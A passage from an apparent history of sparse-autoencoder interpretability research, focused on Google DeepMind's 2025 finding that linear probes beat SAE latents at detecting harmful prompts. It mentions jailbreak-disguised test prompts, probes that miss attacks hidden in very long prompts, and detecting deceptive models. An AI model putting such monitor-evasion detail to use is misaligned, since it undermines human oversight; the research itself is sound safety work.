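They also thought their set of features was probably orders of magnitude short of complete. Finding the rest with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did. Another problem was that a model may spread one feature over several layers, while an SAE reads activations at a single point. The team used the residual stream, which it expected to reduce this problem but not remove it.

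Anthropic's "Scaling Monosemanticity" presented latents for deception, security flaws in code and biological weapons as relevant to safety, but stated that it had not shown any of them to be useful for safety work.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" included a small comparison with probes. For a few concepts, the team built a probe from the same handful of examples it had used to find a latent, subtracting the activations on examples without the concept from those on examples with it. The team could not interpret the resulting directions, and in most cases could not steer the model with them. It acknowledged that this was a weak form of the baseline, since researchers normally train probes on far more data, and left open whether the latents' advantage would matter in practice.

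In August Anthropic tried to improve its evaluation by having a Claude model predict which of two texts would activate a latent, partly because latents often failed to fire where their labels implied they should. A latent for flowers, for example, might respond to one kind of flower but not another. The team kept the candidate measures that improved when the training loss improved, on the strong assumption that a lower loss meant better latents. The measures it kept are therefore poor evidence on whether that assumption is true.

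### Olah's five hurdles

In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah, who co-founded the company and led its interpretability work, listed the main obstacles that remained for interpretability. A year earlier he would have put superposition first, but sparse autoencoders had since made progress on it. Five other problems now stood out: missing features, features spread across layers, superposition in attention heads, interference between weights, and the difficulty of understanding the whole model from millions of small parts. Olah was still optimistic because researchers had barely explored these problems and could work on them in parallel.

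A companion note gave an example of the missing features. Anthropic's SAE had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude had also learned about individual coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, the model should have at least a hundred times as many features of this kind as the SAE had found. Olah compared the missing features to dark matter because they might make up most of the model's features and be too rare for an SAE ever to detect. The argument assumes that the model has a separate feature for each of these places, which nobody had shown.

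Interference became more prominent later. Because features overlap, some of the weights connecting them are only side effects of the overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, July 2025) called this a central issue for explaining how a model works in general rather than how it produced one particular output.

### OpenAI's estimate of what an SAE loses

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure how much of a model an SAE leaves out. They replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions from their SAE of 16 million latents. GPT-4's text-prediction loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

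Earlier papers had mostly used a more flattering measure, which compares the damage done by the SAE with the damage done by setting the activations to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

If a model's loss is 2, and rises to 3 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations and to 13 when zeros replace them, the SAE has recovered 10/11, or 91%, of the loss. Yet a rise from 2 to 3 means the model is severely less capable. The score is high because zeroing the activations does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. OpenAI's SAE scored 98.2% on this measure, which the team reported in a footnote "for completeness".

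That example comes from a discussion of a post by the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq, who thought many people outside the field did not realise how much SAEs degrade a model. Bushnaq knew of no better result than OpenAI's 10% and guessed that most SAEs would score between 1% and 10%. Using an SAE at one layer is also easier than tracing a whole computation, which requires several SAEs at once.

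The estimate doesn't mean that the SAE missed 90% of GPT-4's features, because nobody knows how features translate into loss. One reply to Bushnaq argued that SAEs could still be useful despite the drop, and that researchers should therefore judge them on downstream tasks. Outsiders also couldn't check the number, because converting loss into computing power requires a reliable curve relating the two, and only OpenAI had one for GPT-4. But OpenAI is unlikely to have deliberately exaggerated the SAE's quality, since the usual measure would have let it report a much more flattering 98.2%.

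OpenAI's announcement for a wider public, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), also listed the tenfold loss as a limitation, along with many latents that fired in no clear pattern and the lack of good ways to check an interpretation. OpenAI estimated that mapping all of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of latents.

Gao and colleagues also criticised a scoring method that some of them had helped to introduce in 2023. In this method, a language model writes an explanation of when a neuron or latent fires, and uses it to predict where that neuron or latent fires in other text. The score depends mostly on whether the explanation covers the cases where the latent fires, and much less on whether it also covers cases where the latent doesn't fire. One latent fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that mentioned only the word "stop" scored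 well, although it would be wrong wherever the word appeared in another phrase. The team warned that this problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

### Latents as classifiers

By October 2024, a year after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic had directly compared latents with probes on a task that might matter in practice. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. Some classifiers used a model's raw activations, as an ordinary linear probe does, and others used the latents of an SAE. The team ran the comparison on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one labeled "human".

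The team had helped the SAEs somewhat by training them on extra biology text. Each prompt has many tokens, so the researchers had to choose between using each latent's activation at the last token and its highest activation anywhere in the prompt.

With the highest values, latents did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic prompts, or slightly better. On the human set, raw activations did slightly better for Claude 3 Sonnet. The comparison on the human set is probably more important, since a real monitor has to handle prompts that people write. The team suspected the latents might have overfitted to the synthetic data.

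The latents had their clearest advantage over raw activations on prompts that the team had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into an encoding such as base64. On these prompts, the latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The gain is useful, but it comes from one altered dataset and an SAE whose training data was 90% biology.

Latents were more clearly useful for showing what a classifier had learned. One latent that responded to instructions about academic formatting counted strongly towards "harmless". Such instructions appeared mostly in harmless prompts in the synthetic data, so the classifier had learned a shortcut. The researchers showed that the same shortcut could mislead the classifier based on raw activations, where it would have been much harder to spot. Probes alone don't offer this benefit, although it concerns flaws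 in a dataset more than the workings of the model.

The team also trained a classifier on only the part of each activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. It performed about as well as classifiers based on the latents or the full activations, which shows that an SAE can leave plenty of task-relevant information outside its latents. The researchers suggested that shrinkage leaves traces of every feature in the unreconstructed part, but they did not investigate this.

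Bricken and colleagues acknowledged at the start of their note that "many theorized benefits of these features have not yet been realized". They called raw activations a strong baseline that might be preferable when performance mattered most, because using latents made the classifier considerably more complex. The note was still more favourable to SAEs than the tests Google DeepMind published five months later.

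### Google DeepMind adopts the format

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's team released its first informal progress update, which it described as inspired by Anthropic's. Like Anthropic, the team asked readers to treat the results as they would those of a colleague at a lab meeting, and it warned that it expected to be wrong about some of them. The update included early successes, negative results, and replications such as the test of ghost grads.

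Two of the negative results came from Google DeepMind's search for a setting where the true features are known. The team first trained SAEs on the toy networks from *Toy Models of Superposition*, but reported that this was too easy. The SAEs usually recovered the features perfectly without any of the tricks that language models require, and their performance changed sharply at the true number of features. The team had never seen such a clean change in a language model.

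The team then tried Tracr, a tool that converts a known program into the weights of a transformer. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own dimension, so the team had to compress the models to create superposition. The compressed models did not seem to carry out the original program faithfully. For instance, they made mistakes that the program does not make. The team eventually concluded that a model with one task may benefit little from superposition, since it needs all its variables at the same time. It gave up on compression and published the failure to save others the effort.

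The team's attempt to put SAEs to practical use had mixed results. Researchers can steer a model by adding a vector to its residual stream, such as the difference between its activations for "Anger" and "Calm". Adding a single latent for anger worked better than the original vector. For a wedding vector, the SAE's reconstruction worked slightly worse than the original, and a version the team assembled from the latents with obvious meanings worked much worse. Some of the most important latents were ones the team would not have picked.

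In its *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained that it had tried steering partly because interpretability was "not currently very useful for downstream applications". The team was still enthusiastic about SAEs at the time, and scaling them up was one of its two main goals. In March 2025 it reported in the same series that it had tested SAEs against linear probes and had decided to deprioritise SAEs.

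## March 2025: Google DeepMind tests sparse autoencoders against a simpler method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 26 March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The task was to detect prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful. A linear probe did this almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Classifiers built from a few SAE latents did worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to have an advantage. The results came almost eighteen months after *Towards Monosemanticity* and seven months after the team released a large collection of its own SAEs.

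### Why the team wanted a practical test

Smith and colleagues distinguished two hopes for SAEs. The ambitious one was that latents would be a complete, cleanly separated set of the model's own concepts. By early 2025 the team thought current SAEs were far from this, and it was no longer sure that such a set existed. The more modest hope was that SAEs would give an imperfect picture of a model that was still good enough to debug a puzzling failure, or to tell whether the model was only pretending to share its developers' aims.

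The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve such purposes, they should already make something new possible. It looked for a downstream task that was easy to score, mattered to other people, and plausibly gave SAEs an advantage. The team would count it as a success if SAEs beat the baseline or came close to it using a clearly different method. Even if the SAEs failed, researchers could use the task to measure later ones.

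This reasoning has a gap, because a method might not be useful for anything until it reaches a certain quality. But after so much work on SAEs, it was reasonable to ask for some sign of practical value.

### The prediction

A linear probe can put weight on every one of the thousands of numbers in an activation. That freedom lets it pick up any pattern that happens to separate the training examples, including accidental ones. A sparse SAE probe may use only k latents, where k is small:

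score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ + c

If the latents match the model's concepts, the few that best separate harmful from harmless prompts should be the ones that matter most. The team therefore predicted that a sparse SAE probe would generalise better than a linear probe to out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts. It did not expect SAEs to do better on prompts like those in the training set, because linear probes, unlike SAEs, are trained directly on the labels.

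Suppose every harmful prompt in the training data is an instruction and every harmless one is a question. A linear probe might learn the score 0.6 × danger + 0.4 × instruction, where both properties run from 0 to 1. This score ranks the training prompts perfectly, but in new data it gives 0.30 to a harmful question with a danger of 0.5 and 0.40 to a harmless instruction with a danger of 0, so it ranks them in the wrong order. A probe that uses only a latent for danger scores them 0.5 and 0 and ranks them correctly.

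The example depends on choosing the right latent. A latent for instructions would also separate the training prompts perfectly, and a probe that used it alone would get the new pair wrong. Sparsity limits how many patterns a probe can use, but it doesn't ensure that it uses the right ones. After seeing the results, the team was less confident in its original argument.

### The model and the prompts

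The team used Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of a Google model with nine billion parameters and publicly available weights. The SAEs came from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a collection trained on all layers of the smaller Gemma 2 models. These SAEs use an activation function called JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Seven of the eight people credited with the 2025 test had also worked on this collection.

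The classifiers had to detect a user's harmful intent, whether or not the model complied. The training prompts were harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless, ordinary instructions and questions from Alpaca, both public datasets. The out-of-distribution prompts came from other sources, including OR-Bench, which has prompts that sound toxic and that models often refuse by mistake.

To make the task harder, the team disguised harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safety training. Most of these ask the model to play a role, and one is a string of characters found by an automated search. The team also built harmless prompts that contain the text of a harmful request but ask only for a trivial operation on its wording. A classifier that only reacts to alarming words should fail on these harmless prompts.

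| | Training and validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench, Alpaca | OR-Bench, AdvBench (another set of harmful requests), internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four | Two others |
| Ways of making lookalikes | Two | Two others |
| Prompts | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

When the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it put the weaker ones in the training set to make the out-of-distribution test harder.

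### How the team built the classifiers

A model computes an activation for every token at every layer, so the team had to choose which ones to use. Layer 20 gave the most reliable results. The team tried using each latent's highest value across the prompt, and using only its value at the marker that ends the user's turn. The highest value worked slightly better. Anthropic had found a larger benefit from this in its 2024 classifier study, and the DeepMind team suspected theirs was smaller because Gemma's activations at the end of the turn already contained the relevant information.

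The team tested single latents and combinations of up to 50. To choose them, it compared each latent's average value on harmful and harmless training prompts and kept those with the largest differences. It also tried fitting a classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, then retraining it on the latents that remained. The two methods gave similar results.

### The linear probe won

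The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts, where it would rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in a thousand. This surprised the team, which had thought harmful intent was complex to detect.

Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training prompts. Combinations of latents fitted the training prompts and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but lost accuracy on the out-of-distribution prompts, while the linear probe lost almost none. Smith and colleagues called this "the opposite of what we predicted".

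The post is less clear about the size of the gap. According to its opening summary, the sparse probes needed about 20 latents to fit the training set and performed distinctly worse out of distribution. But in the detailed results, sparse probes with five or more latents came close to the linear probe, although a small gap generally remained. The best single latent from an improved SAE also came close in some cases. The ranking of the two methods is therefore well supported, but SAEs did not fail completely at the task.

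### Attempts to help the SAEs

After the first disappointing results, the team worried that the comparison was unfair. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on its activations from ordinary web-style text formatted as user prompts, not from real conversations, so they might lack latents for things that matter mainly in chat.

The team used chat data both to train new SAEs from scratch and to continue training the existing ones, which is called fine-tuning. The two approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning was quicker, so the team used it for the main results. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap between the SAEs and the linear probe.

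Further changes made no clear difference. The team reset some latents to random values before fine-tuning, in case existing latents were too fixed to learn anything new. It also added the probe's training prompts to the SAE's training data. This should have helped the SAE learn the relevant concepts, so a lack of suitable data is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The team acknowledged that its measurements might have been too noisy to show smaller improvements.

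This work also exposed a weakness in a common measure of SAE quality. Researchers often score a language model's explanation of each latent and average the scores, giving every latent equal weight however often it fires. For example, if an SAE has 990 latents that score 0.9 and each fire on one token in 10,000, and ten latents that score 0.1 and each fire on half of all tokens, the plain average is 0.89. Weighting each latent by how often it fires lowers the average to 0.12, which better reflects what a researcher would see when looking at a typical token.

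The team recommended reporting both averages. Even the weighted average did not always match the results of the practical test. Resetting latents before fine-tuning could make an SAE less interpretable than the original, although it still did better at detecting harmful prompts.

### What the reconstructions lost

A sparse probe might fail because the SAE has lost the relevant information, or because a few latents are not enough to express it. To separate these possibilities, the team trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction of each activation. If x is the activation, x̂ the reconstruction and e the error, a linear probe's score on the activation splits into two parts (leaving out the probe's constant):

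w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

The first part in turn depends on all the latents that fire, through their directions dᵢ and the decoder's constant c:

w · x̂ = w · c + f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + f₃(w · d₃) + …

A probe trained on x̂ can therefore draw on every latent at once. If it still does worse than a probe trained on x, the limit on the number of latents cannot be the reason. The team reported how much worse it did, presumably in AUROC:

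| SAE | Training | Test, same distribution | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the reconstruction was almost as good as the activation. On OOD prompts, using the reconstruction lowered the AUROC by 0.048, from about 0.999 to about 0.951, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from roughly one in a thousand to one in twenty. Someone who tested only on familiar prompts would have concluded that the SAE kept nearly all the relevant information.

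The team took the loss in performance as a sign that SAEs discard information about harmful intent. This is the most natural reading, and it fits Anthropic's finding that the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct is enough to train a good classifier. But it isn't quite proven, because both probes were trained on the same prompts, and the one trained on reconstructions may have learned a different direction that happened to transfer badly. Training a probe on reconstructions of the OOD prompts would show whether they still contain the information.

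Fine-tuning reduced this loss by only about a fifth but closed about half the gap for the sparse probes. It apparently did more to concentrate the concept in a few latents than to recover what the SAE had missed.

### Question marks

The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated the HarmBench prompts from the Alpaca prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Some Alpaca prompts were questions, while all the HarmBench prompts were instructions, so a classifier could score well partly by checking for a question mark. The team found other accidental differences, such as how often prompts ended in brackets, and gave both sets the same formatting before running the main experiment.

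The team was not sure it would have noticed the problem without the SAE, except by reading through the prompts. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used SAE latents to find a similar flaw in a dataset of human- and AI-written text, then showed that a linear probe could have revealed it too. When they ran the probe over a large body of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

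The clean-up also helped the linear probe. If the questions had stayed in, the linear probe would presumably have learned to rely on them and done worse on the OOD prompts. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this biased the comparison slightly against SAEs, since the better-performing probe had benefited from them.

It is unclear how much the clean-up biased the comparison, because it also helped the sparse probes. The question-mark latent was among the best at separating the original data, so a sparse probe would probably have chosen it and made the same mistake. The team had expected sparse probes to have an advantage because they would resist accidental patterns. A comparison on the original data would have tested this prediction more directly, but the team did not report one.

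The episode supports using SAEs to inspect data. The team pointed out that researchers could look for such flaws with an SAE on a small model, then train a probe on a much larger one. The discovery was about the dataset and taught the team little about how Gemma works.

### Four possible explanations

A classifier can learn three kinds of pattern from its training data: noise, which holds only for those examples; spurious correlations, which hold for that kind of data but not elsewhere; and the true signal, which holds everywhere. Both methods were nearly perfect on new prompts similar to the training data, so neither had learned much noise. The out-of-distribution (OOD) gap must mean that the sparse probes relied more on spurious correlations or captured less of the true signal. The team considered four possible reasons for this.

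| Possible reason | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | SAEs in principle, or the choice of task |
| The latents match the relevant concepts only roughly | Current SAEs |
| The SAE's dictionary lacks some of the relevant directions | Current SAEs |
| The dictionary contains spurious patterns as well as true ones, and a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the true ones | The prediction about sparse probes |

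If harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, even a perfect SAE would do worse than the linear probe on this test. That could be a fundamental problem, because people want interpretability tools to find things like harmful intent. It could also mean that "harmful" is a vague label that depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the datasets. The team noted that vagueness is a less convincing explanation because the linear probe transferred well to prompts from different sources. But a linear probe can add up small contributions from hundreds of concepts, which a sparse probe cannot do, so the linear probe's success does not show that the model has a single concept of harm.

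One commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues suggested that the model might have a concept close to, but not the same as, the benchmarks' concept of harmful intent, and the experiment can't rule this out. An SAE that captured the model's concept would then score lower than a probe trained on the benchmarks' concept, even though the SAE described the model more faithfully.

The two explanations based on flaws in current SAEs have the most direct support. The loss on reconstructions suggests that the SAEs miss some directions, and the improvement from fine-tuning suggests that the original latents matched the concept poorly. Better training might fix both problems, but the experiment does not show that it would.

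If the remaining explanation is right, removing the latents that look spurious could help. The team had in effect already done this by cleaning the data, and the gap remained. Kantamneni and colleagues tried removing such latents on three other tasks. Performance improved on two and worsened on the third, and the improvements were small compared with the drop in performance on OOD data.

The DeepMind team guessed that several of the four were true. It had also become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, went further in a public exchange with Neel Nanda. Marks argued that sparse probes might not generalise much better even if SAEs broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on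 only a few concepts, which is not really a question about SAEs.

This is a strong objection to the sparse-probe results, but it does not apply to the reconstruction results, because those probes could use all the latents. The loss of up to 0.048 in those results is smaller than the headline figure, but it is better evidence of a fault in the SAEs themselves.

### One task and one model

The linear probe's AUROC of 0.999 makes the comparison less informative, because it left an SAE almost no room to do better. A task where linear probes often fail on unfamiliar data would have been a better test, because the predicted advantage of SAEs could have appeared there.

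Later studies suggest that detecting harmful requests can be such a task. Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, September 2025) trained probes on several chat models, using Alpaca for harmless prompts and one of two sets of harmful ones. The probes classified over 98% of familiar prompts correctly. On harmful prompts from HarmBench, which was not in their training data, accuracy fell to 30% or less for nearly every model, and to zero in one case. The probes had learned to recognise typical phrasing and trigger words. When the researchers replaced the harmful content with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, the probes still labelled most of the prompts harmful.

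These figures conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, while AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the prompts. Suppose a probe with a threshold of 0.5 gives every harmful prompt in a new dataset a score of 0.4 and every harmless one 0.2. It labels all the harmful prompts harmless, yet its AUROC is a perfect 1. The training data also differed. The DeepMind team had included harmless prompts that contained harmful text, which should discourage a probe from relying on trigger words. The disguises it held out for testing were broadly similar to the ones in training, so its OOD test may have been fairly easy.

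OR-Bench, one of the sources in DeepMind's OOD set, has since proved difficult for other linear probes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on 450 prompts from a different dataset. These probes flagged as harmful 29 to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not. Tsatsos concluded that the probes were partly detecting whether a prompt sounds harmful.

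Four members of the 2025 team also worked on a much harder version of the problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble legitimate security work. With a threshold that kept false alarms on ordinary prompts to about 1%, a simple linear probe missed 70% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks and 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. It averaged its score over all tokens, so a 50-token harmful request in a 900,000-token prompt would contribute less than 0.01% of the average. A more elaborate probe, which scored text by its highest-scoring short stretch, missed 2% and 3% of these attacks, respectively.

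None of this shows that SAEs would have done better. Kramár and colleagues solved much of their problem with better probes. On the task of recognising whether a question can be answered, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found that results varied widely between out-of-distribution datasets. A few SAE latents matched the linear probe on one dataset, and both methods did badly on another. How the two methods rank on one task is therefore a poor guide to how they will rank on the next.

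The experiment also covered only one layer of one model with nine billion parameters. It tested a property that people had defined in advance and labelled in thousands of examples, which is ideal for a linear probe. The accidental discovery about question marks was the only evidence on whether SAEs can reveal things nobody had thought to label.

Smith and colleagues accepted much of this. They wrote that one failure might only mean the task was badly suited to SAEs, just as one success might not carry over to other tasks. They found the results disheartening but would not have changed direction because of them alone. Their decision also rested on similar comparisons that other groups had been running at the same time.

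## 2025: parallel studies, the decision to deprioritise, and the replies

By March 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its harmful-intent results, three other studies had compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler methods. SAEs did worse at classifying text and at steering what a model writes, and no better overall at removing knowledge from a model. These results helped change the DeepMind team's mind, but they were not entirely independent, because team members had co-written two of the studies.

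### Probing on 113 datasets

The most thorough of the three appeared in February 2025. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels of MIT led it, with Max Tegmark, also of MIT, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team. Nanda was the senior author. The work began in MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to perform worse than ordinary probes when training data was good and plentiful, but hoped that restricting a classifier to a few latents would help when the data was poor. They tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from simple ones, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", to ones that are hard even for people, such as whether a newspaper ran a given headline on its front page. Most experiments used Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs, and the team repeated the main ones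 on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

For each SAE probe, the team chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression (the usual way to train a linear probe) and small neural networks.

The team measured what a researcher would gain by adding SAE probes to the methods already available. For each task, it picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded that method's score on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. For example, if logistic regression scored 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scored 0.91 and 0.87, a researcher who had the SAE probe would pick it and score 0.02 lower on the test data. The team called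 this the "quiver of arrows" approach. It guards against trying many SAEs, keeping whichever does best on the test data, and concluding that SAEs are better.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team then made the conditions harder.

| Condition | What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
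| Class imbalance | Between 5% and 95% of examples positive | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Test prompts translated or otherwise altered, on eight tasks | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

Under label noise and covariate shift, the validation data no longer resembles the test data, so the team couldn't use it to choose a method and instead compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

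The "living room" task shows that a latent can match a concept less well than it seems to. One latent detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the team translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. Kantamneni and Engels had earlier blamed the mostly English text DeepMind trained these SAEs on, so other SAEs might do better.

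The study had small biases in both directions. It used activations only from layer 20, where the baselines did best, although an SAE might capture some concepts more cleanly at another layer. It also chose which SAEs to use partly by their average test scores, which favours SAEs. Neither choice is likely to have hidden a consistent advantage across so many tasks. The team raised a more serious limitation, which is that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help only a little with probing.

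It also checked whether SAEs were getting better for probing. Across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, probing performance rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant. Over the same period, researchers reported steady improvements in reconstruction and sparsity.

### Gains that disappeared

A few months before the paper, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels had published much more favourable results from a two-week project in *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!* Across more than 60 datasets and a range of training sizes, SAE probes beat the best baseline 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, they won on around 40% of the datasets, and with more flipped they won on over 60%. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that SAE probes were "a useful addition to a practitioner's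 toolkit". They later added a note at the top of the post withdrawing this conclusion in almost the same words.

Part of the reversal comes from using a better test. A method that wins 27% of the time is useful only to someone who can tell in advance when it will win, and the quiver test measures whether a researcher could. The change on label noise is harder to explain. Stronger baselines may not fully account for it, because the post used an SAE with a million latents and the paper used one with about 16,000. In their March summary of this work, Smith and colleagues still credited SAE probes with an advantage when labels are highly corrupted, which the post had found but the paper had not confirmed.

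Stronger baselines clearly mattered in another experiment. In October 2024 Anthropic had found a modest advantage for latents when it took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. For raw activations, it had likewise taken the highest value of each component separately. Kantamneni and colleagues pointed out that this is a poor way to handle raw activations. If two tokens have the activations (3, −1) and (−2, 4), the result is (3, 4), which describes neither token. A latent's highest value is meaningful because each latent is supposed to stand for one property.

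The team's alternative was a probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to. It has two lists of weights, q and v. For each token's activation xₜ, q gives a relevance score and v gives a verdict, and the probe averages the verdicts by relevance:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ), where the shares aₜ are the softmax of q · xₜ

Suppose three tokens have verdicts of 0, 5 and 1 and relevance scores of 0, 3 and 0. The middle token gets about 91% of the weight, and the probe's score is about 4.6. A probe that used only the last token would score 1.

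When both methods used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value across tokens raised this to 19.6%, which would have looked promising on its own. Adding a new probe to the baselines lowered it to 8.7%.

Simpler methods also matched the SAEs' interpretability findings. One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences and disagreed with many of the labels in CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences that people have marked as grammatical or not. The latent often seemed to be right. When the team asked three large language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. The team then found that logistic regression flagged the same kind of error, so the discovery did not require an SAE, as it had first seemed to. The latent was still the best classifier on the mislabelled sentences, but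 its accuracy over all the sentences was about the same as the other classifiers', so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

Kantamneni and colleagues published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. They described their results as one data point, not a wholesale critique of SAEs.

### Unlearning and steering

In October 2024, Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy tried to use SAEs to make two small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon (*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*). Farrell and Lau were MATS scholars, and Conmy was one of the DeepMind team members who signed the March announcement. They tested each model only on multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for the older model. Setting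 a relevant latent to zero didn't work, but setting it to a negative value whenever it fired did. On one question, setting a latent for evolution and adaptation to about −20 moved the model from the right answer to a wrong one, with over 99% confidence. On the newer model, changing 10 to 20 latents removed about as much knowledge as RMU, an existing method that retrains part of the model. It damaged answers on unrelated subjects such as geography more than RMU did, but seemed to damage the prediction of ordinary text less. They concluded that either SAEs or the way of using them would have to improve before the method could compete.

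The steering study, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), was written mostly by researchers at Stanford University. None of them belonged to DeepMind's team, though they thanked Nanda for advice on choosing latents. *AxBench* tested a range of methods on 500 concepts taken from published labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. SAEs averaged 0.165, while telling the model to include the concept scored 0.894. At detecting concepts, SAE latents had an AUROC of 0.695, against 0.942 for the difference between average activations with and without the concept. Bad labels caused much of this detection gap, since the AUROC rose to 0.917 when the researchers used labelled examples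 to choose the latent. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering, where the score fell slightly to 0.157. The researchers also had an interest in promoting their own method, which scored 0.543 on steering, but this cannot account for the gap between SAEs and a plain prompt. Linear probes, which did best in DeepMind's experiment, steered worse than SAEs, at 0.098.

### What changed the team's mind

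The shortage of successes worried Smith and colleagues more than any single failure. They argued that if SAEs were a big advance, tasks where SAEs beat the baselines should not be so hard to find. They knew of some positive results, such as using SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), but considered most of them niche or contrived. They also noted that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had just found that linear probes detected deception better than SAEs did.

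In a public exchange that included Marks, Nanda cited the many faults found in SAEs as a further reason. SAEs miss some features and merge others that often occur together into one latent. A latent may also fail to fire on inputs that plainly fit its description, sometimes because a more specific latent fires instead, which researchers call absorption. Nanda also acknowledged that it was awkward to announce a broad change of view alongside one experiment, because readers would naturally assume the experiment had caused it.

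A lack of successes is weaker evidence when the search has been narrow, and this search was narrower than the number of studies suggests. Rajamanoharan, Nanda and Conmy all signed the announcement as well as one of the earlier papers. All four studies relied largely on Gemma models and on SAEs that DeepMind had trained, so a flaw specific to those SAEs could have affected all four. The replication on Llama, which used another group's SAEs, and the outside study from Stanford reduce this concern but don't eliminate it. However, Gemma Scope was among the best public collections of SAEs, and the people testing it included some who had built it.

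### What DeepMind decided, and what it did next

The team decided to stop prioritising fundamental SAE research, meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves, "for the moment". This was narrower than many later summaries suggested, because the team would keep using SAEs where they helped, for example to investigate puzzling behaviour or flaws in a dataset. It explicitly did not commit to giving them up, and it would consider returning to the research if someone made progress on the core problems. It also planned to continue other interpretability work, studying how models change during further training, models built to be deceptive, and models that reason at length before answering.

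The team thought that SAEs and related tools, including transcoders, were unlikely to be a "gamechanger any time soon" and plausibly never would be. It speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It still wanted other people to work on SAEs, but to focus on finding and fixing their limitations and spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The team found one recent design, the Matryoshka SAE, encouraging because it seemed to reduce absorption.

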